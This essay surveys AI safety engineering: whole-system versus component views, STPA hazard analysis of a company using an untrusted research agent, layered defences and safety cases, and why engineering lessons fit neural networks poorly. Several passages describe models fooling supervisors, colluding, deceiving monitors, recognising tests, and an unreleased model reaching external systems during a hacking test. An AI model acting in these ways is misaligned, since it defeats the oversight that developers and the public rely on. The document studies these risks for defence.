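Some AI safety researchers conclude from this history that nobody can make an AI system safe by working on its parts. Others conclude that dividing the problem is the only practical way to make progress. These views can both be true, because a team can divide its research without dividing the system it eventually builds.

### Arguments for looking at the whole system

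The most general argument comes from the study of complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems. Anyone who analyses parts separately assumes that separating them does not change how they behave, which is false in a complex system because the parts keep influencing each other. AI models and the companies that build them are complex systems. Researchers who accept these premises want safety work to cover everything that contributes to accidents, including a company's attitude to safety, and want the field to spread its effort over many approaches.

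The argument pays too little attention to how strong the influences are. Heat passes between all the rooms in Simon's building, yet an engineer can study one room by itself for an afternoon. Some supporters add that even studying every pair of parts is not enough. The software failures that Kuhn and colleagues counted support this, since tests of every pair would have missed some failures in every system. But no failure needed more than six conditions, which is a reason to study small groups of parts rather than give up on dividing the system.

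Another argument is that complex systems are hard to control because they adapt. A new motorway attracts drivers until it is as congested as the old road, and bacteria that survive a weak dose of antibiotic become harder to kill. If trained networks adapt in a similar way, reliable parts, separate modules and backups may not be enough. In that case, developers should use good supervisors from the start of training, because a model that begins with easily fooled supervisors may learn to fool them and get better at it as the supervisors improve.

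Drivers and bacteria benefit from getting around a control, but a single weight in a network does not. The comparison works better for the model as a whole, since training can reward it for exploiting a flawed check. These examples also mostly describe one attempt at control, whereas Anthropic's automated researchers measured the result of each attempt and reduced ten failures together.

Amodei and colleagues (2016) divided accident prevention into five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Raji and Dobbe (2024) responded in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* by looking for real cases of three of those problems and basing their argument on those failures.

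Raji and Dobbe chose the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida as examples of harm that a system does while it is still learning. The Tesla did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Its driver could have taken over at any moment but did not, and US investigators named overreliance on automation as one of the causes. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main cause of both crashes was how people engaged with the safety feature, not how the feature worked.

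The Tempe crash only partly supports this conclusion. Uber's managers could review their operators' behavior but rarely did, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. (Raji and Dobbe give the official cause as Uber's inadequate safety culture.) But Uber's software delayed braking, and in Volvo's simulation the system that Uber had switched off usually avoided the pedestrian. Technical changes might have prevented the crash even with a distracted operator.

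Their example of unwanted side effects is more convincing. Netflix released subscribers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. The harm came from the decision to publish the data, so examining the recommendation program could not have revealed it.

Their third case is a cancer treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the developers from using patient records, so they used medical guidelines and published studies instead. Then regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation after results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four patients were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool with real patients. Amodei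 and colleagues had already listed the difficulty of supervising a system when proper checks are too expensive, so this case fits their division of the problem quite well.

Raji and Dobbe picked cases to match the problems, so the cases can't show how often AI failures have causes outside the technology.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on misuse. Whether a text does harm often depends on how somebody uses it, and the model that writes the text has no information about that use. For example, a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, can be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the linked web page, which the criminal need not show to the model.

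Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for persuasive emails, 100 of them from criminals, and cannot tell which are which. If it refuses half of them at random, it stops about 50 criminals and turns away about 4,950 honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where the attacks happen, such as in the software that scans incoming email. They also want deliberate attacks on the models to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do, and they want outside groups to lead this work because developers have little reason to look hard for misuse they cannot prevent.

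They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they consider their argument weaker for accidents than for misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, accepts many of their points but rejects any general rule about where protections belong, because some work best in the model and others in the system around it.

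The argument also depends on the model having little of the relevant context. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has most of that context, and its developers can train it to refuse. The argument does not cover the fine-tuned models that suggested electrocution in response to innocent questions, either. Changing the system around such a model might contain it, but the fault is in the model's weights.

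Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, follows Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and technology, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. If safety depends on use, nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. But a company may still be able to build a safe product around a general-purpose model. Electric motors are also general-purpose, and engineers judge the safety of the lift or saw that contains one.

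### Hazard analysis of an AI company

AI companies say in their safety policies that they identify risks through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but do not describe a systematic method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Leveson's method to an imagined company that uses an AI agent for its research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Several safeguards, including monitoring programs and a human auditor, are meant to stop the agent from passing confidential material to outsiders.

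Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and concentrated on one. The analysis treated the staff, the programs and the agent as parts of a single control structure, then asked how each command could be unsafe and why. It found several kinds of cause:

| Kind of cause | General form in the example |
|---|---|
| Human | Somebody who checks the agent's work can be misled |
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown |
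| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with security procedures |
| Technical | A safeguard contains a programming error |
| Feedback | Nobody can confirm that the safeguard has worked |

Testing the model alone would reveal few of these. The last one resembles the relief valve whose indicator lights showed only that power had reached it, so at least one real accident supports taking it seriously.

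Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these causes. Other researchers had outlined a safety argument for the same imagined company, but they had not meant it to be complete, so its gaps are poor evidence against other ways of looking for hazards. Mylius recommends a trial of STPA at a real company, in which one or two people would compare their results with the company's existing list of risks and record how long the work took.

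Google has tried something similar on conventional software. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. According to the report on the trial, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but that judgement came after the incidents, when the connection was easier to see.

### Arguments for dividing the problem

According to *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a good division makes a designer's choices add up instead of multiplying. Clicking dials save the thief work on Simon's safe for the same reason. Suppose an AI system has three parts, with 100 possible designs for each. A designer who has to search every combination faces 1,000,000 of them, but if the parts are independent, there are only 300 designs to examine.

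The saving depends on the parts being approximately independent, which is a feature of the problem that the researcher cannot choose. The essay divides an AI system into a model of the world, a search process that makes plans, and a process that sets the goal of the search. It later describes the goal-setting process as "entangled" with the other two, so its requirements have to guide the design of the world model and the search process.

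By the essay's own standard, dividing the problem does not achieve the full reduction in cases, but it may achieve much of it. If the best designs for the other two parts depend on the goal-setting process but not on each other, the designer has 100 × (100 + 100) = 20,000 cases to consider, which is far more than 300 but only a fiftieth of the original number. Dividing the problem is also useful when the parts are not independent, because researchers can try each new idea on every subproblem and notice which ideas help with several.

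Some researchers set a stricter test for a good division: each subproblem should involve only a few components of the system, ideally one. Choosing the right aim would then concern only the training objective, and making the system adopt that aim would concern only the network and the way it learns. Separate teams could solve their problems without undoing each other's work.

The GPT-4o update supports this test, if OpenAI's early explanation is right. Staff had assessed several changes separately, but all acted on the same network, so the test would have classed them as one problem. However, it would also group a great many other things together, because almost every training method changes the same weights.

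One reply to this test is that researchers can work on a problem in parts even when the finished solution doesn't divide into those parts. For example, researchers developed logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, by listing properties such a method should have. They found methods with one property, then several, and finally all of them. No part of the final method corresponds to a particular property.

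This is a good reason to study subproblems separately, but it doesn't support combining the separate solutions. The early methods were steps towards a new one, and nobody had to rely on them. Mathematicians could also prove whether a candidate had a property, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about whether a test measures what they care about. One success also can't show how often this approach leads to a complete solution.

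The case for division is weaker when the work being divided is checking a system. An engineer can understand every transistor in a computer, and every line of the program that trains a network, without understanding what the trained network does. Inspecting thousands of small pieces of a model might fail in the same way. But this example shows only that understanding the pieces is sometimes not enough. Larger pieces with few connections between them might be much easier to understand together.

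### Whether layers of protection fail together

Defence in depth is a compromise between the two positions, since developers build the protections separately but rely on them together. Dung and Mai, whose arithmetic showed how much depends on independence, compared seven techniques for making models safe:

- Human feedback trains a model towards answers that people prefer.
- AI feedback replaces the people with another model that follows written principles.
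- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system.
- In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering adjusts patterns in a network's internal activity, much like steering.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks among weaker systems, and the combined results train a stronger one.
- Scientist AI is a proposed design that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

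They asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions. "Yes" in the table means that it might. "Collusion" means that AI systems work together against their supervisors, and "hard to judge" means that checking an answer is about as difficult as producing it.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Abilities grow extreme or jump | Deception appears early | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Training carries over badly |
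|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
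| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to use and the most similar to each other. A developer who combined them would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and the only definite weakness they share is bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. They also recommend public funding for Scientist AI, because private companies are unlikely to accept its cost.

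The table's entries are less settled than they look. Dung and Mai warn that the systems in iterated amplification may deceive and collude, although the table has "No" for both. The entries for emergent misalignment rest mainly on experiments with OpenAI's models in 2025. Domingues and colleagues later found that the same fine-tuning changed some models greatly and others hardly at all, so one answer per technique is too coarse.

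A table of this kind also omits how the techniques might affect each other when combined. Dung and Mai mention that using representation engineering during training might teach a model to deceive more skilfully. If a developer trained a model against certain internal patterns and also monitored those patterns for signs of deception, the training could stop the monitoring from detecting it. Both layers would then fail because one had undermined the other, much as a fix in one component can break an assumption in another.

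Some layers are outside the model, and Dung and Mai set these aside. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI planned to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack". The company revised its protections in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions for its research systems. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

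Containment can work even if a model's training has failed, so it should add protection beyond what the techniques in the table provide. But containment and those techniques are not fully independent, because a model that is very good at hacking is both more dangerous if its training fails and more likely to escape its container.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British regulators formally introduced the idea for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries adopted it. In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. A safety case assesses the whole system, because its main claim is about the system in use and its writer has to explain how the evidence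 about each part supports that claim.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases have lost much of what made industrial ones useful. Supporters justify AI safety cases by the record of safety cases in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification no longer applies if the methods behind that record are left out. The criticism is fair. A plain summary of test results could still help a company decide whether to release a model, but its usefulness would have to be shown without relying on the record from other industries.

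Their main objection is that AI safety cases start too late. These cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. In industry, engineers begin the safety case with the design and update it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because it failed to crash in tests. They think the same approach to AI would cover choices such as what data to train on and whether to build a risky design at all.

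The 737 MAX supports them, because the danger came from a change to the requirements during development, and investigators found no documented safety analysis of that change. The Mars Polar Lander shows that good records do not replace tests, since its engineers had written down the height limit that the software violated.

Feakins and colleagues also worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. The Therac-25's safety analysis, which left out programming errors, comes close to this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

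They are less persuasive when they criticise Hilton and colleagues' proposal to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. They say this breaks up an evaluation that should cover the whole system, yet they also note that industrial safety cases analyse individual components. Separate cases do no harm in themselves if somebody checks that the case for each stage establishes what the other cases assume about it, as in the proofs that Rushby describes.

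Mylius suggests using STPA to build the argument that a system is safe. The writer claims that the system is safe because it prevents each unacceptable loss, that it prevents each loss because it prevents the hazards that could cause it, and so on down to the safeguard against each scenario. When something changes, staff can trace which claims they need to revise. The argument is only as complete as the list of scenarios, and a safeguard against one scenario can create another. For example, treating a missing speed reading as zero would have opened the doors of a moving train. In the trial Mylius recommends, analysts would therefore repeat the analysis after adding the safeguards.

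## Where the engineering lessons break down for trained neural networks

In a hazard analysis like Mylius's, the trained model is one component among several. Ordinary software has most of the properties that engineers rely on to divide, specify, repair and test a machine. A trained network lacks some of these, but it gives its developers a few advantages that aircraft makers don't have.

### Functions that share weights

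Engineers can test a pump by itself because the rest of the plant affects it only through pipes, wires and the surrounding air. Nobody sets such boundaries inside a neural network, where training determines which weights do what.

Training often produces superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and a dimension is one of the numbers that a layer of the network calculates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, as directions spaced like the points of a pentagon.

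Each of these directions is 72° from its neighbours, so they overlap. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1. If a feature is absent but one of its neighbours is present, the reading along the absent feature's direction is cos 72°, or 0.31, instead of zero. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and treating negative results as zero. But if the neighbours on both sides are present, the reading is 0.62, and the subtraction still leaves an error of 0.31. If features occur independently, each in 10 per cent of inputs, both neighbours are present in one input in 100. Testing each feature by itself would never reveal this error.

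Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. Two functions can also share neurons and still be separable. Suppose one wire carries a + b and another carries a − b, where a and b are signals for different jobs. Cutting either wire damages both jobs, but an engineer who knows the arrangement can subtract a from both wires, leaving b and −b, so that only the first job stops.

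Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden arrangements in networks trained on 11 simple tasks. They scored how selectively they could disable each of two unrelated tasks. In one type of network, removing groups of neurons scored 0.00, but removing combinations of activity across neurons scored up to 0.47. In another type, every method scored at least 0.59. For language models, they mainly tested whether the separated activity matched sentences by meaning or by grammar, which is weaker evidence than disabling a function.

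Large language models do divide, at a coarse level, into parts that matter for different kinds of task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most, disrupted them, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. The separation was weaker for physical reasoning, where the falls were 16.0 and 4.1 per cent.

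Finer divisions are harder to find. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 neurons in three smaller models. No neuron had more than 60 per cent of its activity in a single group of school subjects, such as biology and medicine, even though a simple classifier could identify the subject from the network's activity more than 85 per cent of the time. Human languages and computer code did have their own neurons, with almost no overlap between the sets.

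Armstrong and colleagues found that silencing the code neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than silencing the same number of random neurons. Han and colleagues likewise found that code and arithmetic tasks share neurons. A developer who removed a model's programming ability to prevent hacking could therefore also damage its mathematical ability, and a test of programming alone would not detect the damage.

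### Boundaries made by training

Developers can also create boundaries deliberately. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for choosing which weights each piece of training data can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the method to train a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Articles that a classifier had confidently labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method.

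*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a permanent core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off for different customers, so one training run produces 16 versions. Switching on the other three modules did not weaken the model's performance on virology, whereas separately fine-tuned adapters interfered with each other. The method worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues have not tested it on the largest models, or checked whether the separation survives the later training that makes a model into an assistant.

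The design in *FlexOlmo* (2025) comes closer to the way manufacturers buy parts from different suppliers. Data owners train modules independently, each alongside the same public model, and developers combine the modules afterwards. The public model serves as a kind of interface, but it consists of weights, not a document that an engineer could check.

Most of these boundaries are between subjects, which developers can label in the training data. Cloud and colleagues also separated modules by behaviour in a reinforcement learning agent. But honesty matters in answers on every subject, so confining it to one module would be harder than confining knowledge of virology.

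### Requirements that people are still writing

Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and all the code back to a requirement. This kind of tracing should have revealed that the Mars Polar Lander's software requirements were missing a height limit.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why engineers can't trace requirements to the weights of a trained network. The requirements lead to a training process, and nobody chose any of the resulting weights to meet a particular requirement. The paper quotes a report on machine learning in aviation that calls the link "statistical rather than deterministic". Developers can make a model repeat its answer to a question by removing the randomness in how it picks words, but this doesn't connect the weights to the requirements.

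Some companies publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that forced twelve leading models to choose between competing principles. Where the models disagreed, the researchers looked for the cause in the specifications and found contradictions and ambiguous passages. Disagreement suggests a flaw in the specification but doesn't prove one, since training can make models behave differently even when the text is clear. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines the text directly, using a language model to flag contradictions that people then check. A developer can do this before training a model.

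Engineering requirements are less complete than this comparison may suggest. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), safety requirements for machines with trained components are scattered among regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. The faults in the lander and the 737 MAX also began in requirements.

Everyone agrees that a crashed airliner is a loss, so engineers can concentrate on preventing it. With a chatbot, people can disagree about what counts as a failure. If a user asks for help planning a legal but dangerous solo climb, some people would count a refusal as the failure and others would count the help. Testers have to settle that question before they can count failures, and new questions of this kind arise whenever people find new uses for a general-purpose assistant.

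### Fixes without a clear boundary

A programmer who corrects a function can read the changed lines and use a tool to list the other functions that depend on them, as a simple program did for BMW's car software. No tool can yet list every behaviour that depends on a change to a network's weights. Such a change can harm other behaviours, as when training on bad medical advice made models give harmful answers on other subjects, or improve them, as when Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten failures together.

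Researchers have tried to make a network's weights editable like code. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 67 million weights of a small language model into about 10,000 parts that each do a limited job. One part was active mainly at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiling face. They changed that part's output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This was hard to do without affecting other text, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

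Bushnaq and colleagues' edit to how the model handles emoticons worked, but it also changed other predictions. Fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better result, with fewer side effects both near emoticons and in other text. The comparison favoured fine-tuning in one respect, because its training penalised changes to other predictions, while Bushnaq and colleagues used the first editing technique they tried. But they had picked emoticons because only a few parts of the model seemed to deal with them, and editing a behaviour that involves more of the model could easily do worse.

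Parts of a network can also matter jointly. One method marks which parts a given input does not need, and removing those parts usually had little effect on the model's output. But a search for the worst combinations found sets of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal changed the output drastically.

Rerunning old tests after a change is therefore even more important for networks than for code. The tests have to cover much more than closely related behaviour, because nobody knows how far the effects of the change extend.

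### Tests that the component can recognise

A relief valve opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is present. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that leading language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated, although the choice of model that wrote the ordinary conversations used for comparison accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in its measurements. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test thousands of times makes the result more precise but no more accurate as a measure of the model's behaviour outside tests.

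Engineers have faced this problem with people, as when the pilot response times assumed for the 737 MAX came from guidance for test pilots. The remedy is to study people in more realistic conditions, and it also applies to models if the simulated conditions are realistic enough.

### Accidents that people survive and investigate

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied its accidents and regulators acted on the findings. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how the United States divides this work. The NTSB can visit the accident site, read flight and maintenance records, and interview staff, but it cannot make rules. The FAA makes them, and it required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

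*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this separation is essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them. The paper also recommends separating incident reports from legal liability, so that people can report a fault without creating evidence against themselves. The makers of the Therac-25 had no such arrangement and handled complaints about their own machine.

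AI has incident databases, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they cover many industries and lack investigators like aviation's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and notes that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. One proposed method uses a language model to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree. This could suggest where to look, but even a very good model can't get a relevant fact from a report that omits it.

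Learning from accidents also requires that people can still change the next system afterward. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could ground the remaining aircraft and require repairs. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could cause a loss that leaves no such opportunity. Aviation's record is no evidence about how likely that is. But smaller failures can give warning if somebody investigates them, as a physicist eventually did with the Therac-20's tripping fuses.

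### Copies, rollback and inspection

Two aircraft of the same type differ slightly and wear at different rates, but copies of a network's weights are identical and do not wear out. Researchers can therefore damage one copy, measure the effect and start again from an identical intact one, which a manufacturer cannot do with an airliner. Han and colleagues disrupted 46 sets of neurons in each of six models and tested every disruption on 45 other tasks, for a total of 12,420 measurements.

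Copies also let investigators repeat an accident. If a developer has kept the weights, the inputs and any random choices, an investigator can rerun the conversation and change one thing at a time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, because an agent's mistake may depend on a web page or a database that has since changed.

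Identical copies of a network also share the same faults, so having three copies vote gives little protection against a mistake they all make.

The ability to roll back a model is another advantage. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, whereas airlines could not convert a grounded 737 MAX into an older 737. But restoring the weights does not undo the effects of advice users have already followed, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

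Researchers can also record every number that a network calculates, whereas accident investigators often have to infer what a machine was doing. But it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this easier by training small models in which most weights are zero. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The mechanisms behind simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in these sparse models than in ordinary models of the same ability.

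One of those mechanisms determines whether the model closes a list in a computer program with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Engineers want an analysis to predict failures from how a mechanism works, as this one did.

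Weight-sparse transformers are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a large share of the individual weights in such models, but not in ordinary ones.

Explanations of ordinary models need careful checking. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. Autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the tool has found the features the network uses.

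### The software and people around the model

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to customers' files and to email. A filter blocks any outgoing message that contains an account number. Later, a developer adds a tool that compresses large attachments. The tool works, and the filter still passes all its old tests, but the filter cannot read compressed files, so an account number can now leave the company in an attachment.

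This is a missing interaction that doesn't involve the model's weights. An analyst could find it by adding the tool to the control structure and asking when the "send" command would be unsafe. The engineers could then require the filter to block any file it cannot read, and rerun the analysis to see which legitimate messages this would stop.

Permissions are useful for the same reason. If ordinary code lets the assistant open only the files of the customer it is serving, a wrong or malicious request for another customer's files fails no matter what caused it. Engineers can know this without understanding the network, but they have to check that the code leaves no other route to the files and accept that the assistant can't do jobs that need several customers' records.

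*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces incidents to the system's design, its surroundings and the demands of the task, as well as to the model. Tests often leave out the first three. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scores existing benchmarks against eight criteria, including whether they measure a system's ability to ask about an unclear request. It concludes that benchmarks as a group do too little to measure how systems behave in use.

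The engineering lessons apply less well to trained components than to untrained ones, and some components outside the model may also be trained. If the filter is a neural network, updating it can have unexpected side effects, and if it shares training data with the assistant, both may miss the same attack. Human procedures have problems that predate neural networks. A person who approves 300 harmless requests a day will probably check the next one less carefully, much as the operator of Uber's self-driving test car stopped watching the road.

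In the table, "around the model" means ordinary software and human procedures.

| Lesson | Property it needs | Inside the model | Around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the system and check the interfaces | Parts with few, known connections | Partly: broad abilities separate and training can add boundaries, but nobody can list all the connections | Yes, if the analysis includes every tool, data source and person |
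| Check each part against its requirements | Written requirements that people can trace to the part | Mostly no: specifications are disputed and incomplete, and no weight corresponds to a requirement | Yes for code and permissions, less so for human judgement |
| Make a small fix and retest what it affects | A known limit to the effects of the change | No: tests have to cover unrelated behaviour | Mostly, because engineers can trace dependencies in code |
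| Rely on test results | The same behaviour in tests and in use | Not always, since models can often recognise tests | Yes for most code, not always for people |
| Learn from accidents | Failures that people survive and investigate | Partly: investigators can replay a failure but may not find its cause in the weights | Yes, if companies keep logs and independent investigators can read them |
| Compare with an unchanged copy and go back if necessary | Exact copies and saved versions | Yes, more easily than with most machines | Yes for code, but not for people's habits or messages already sent |
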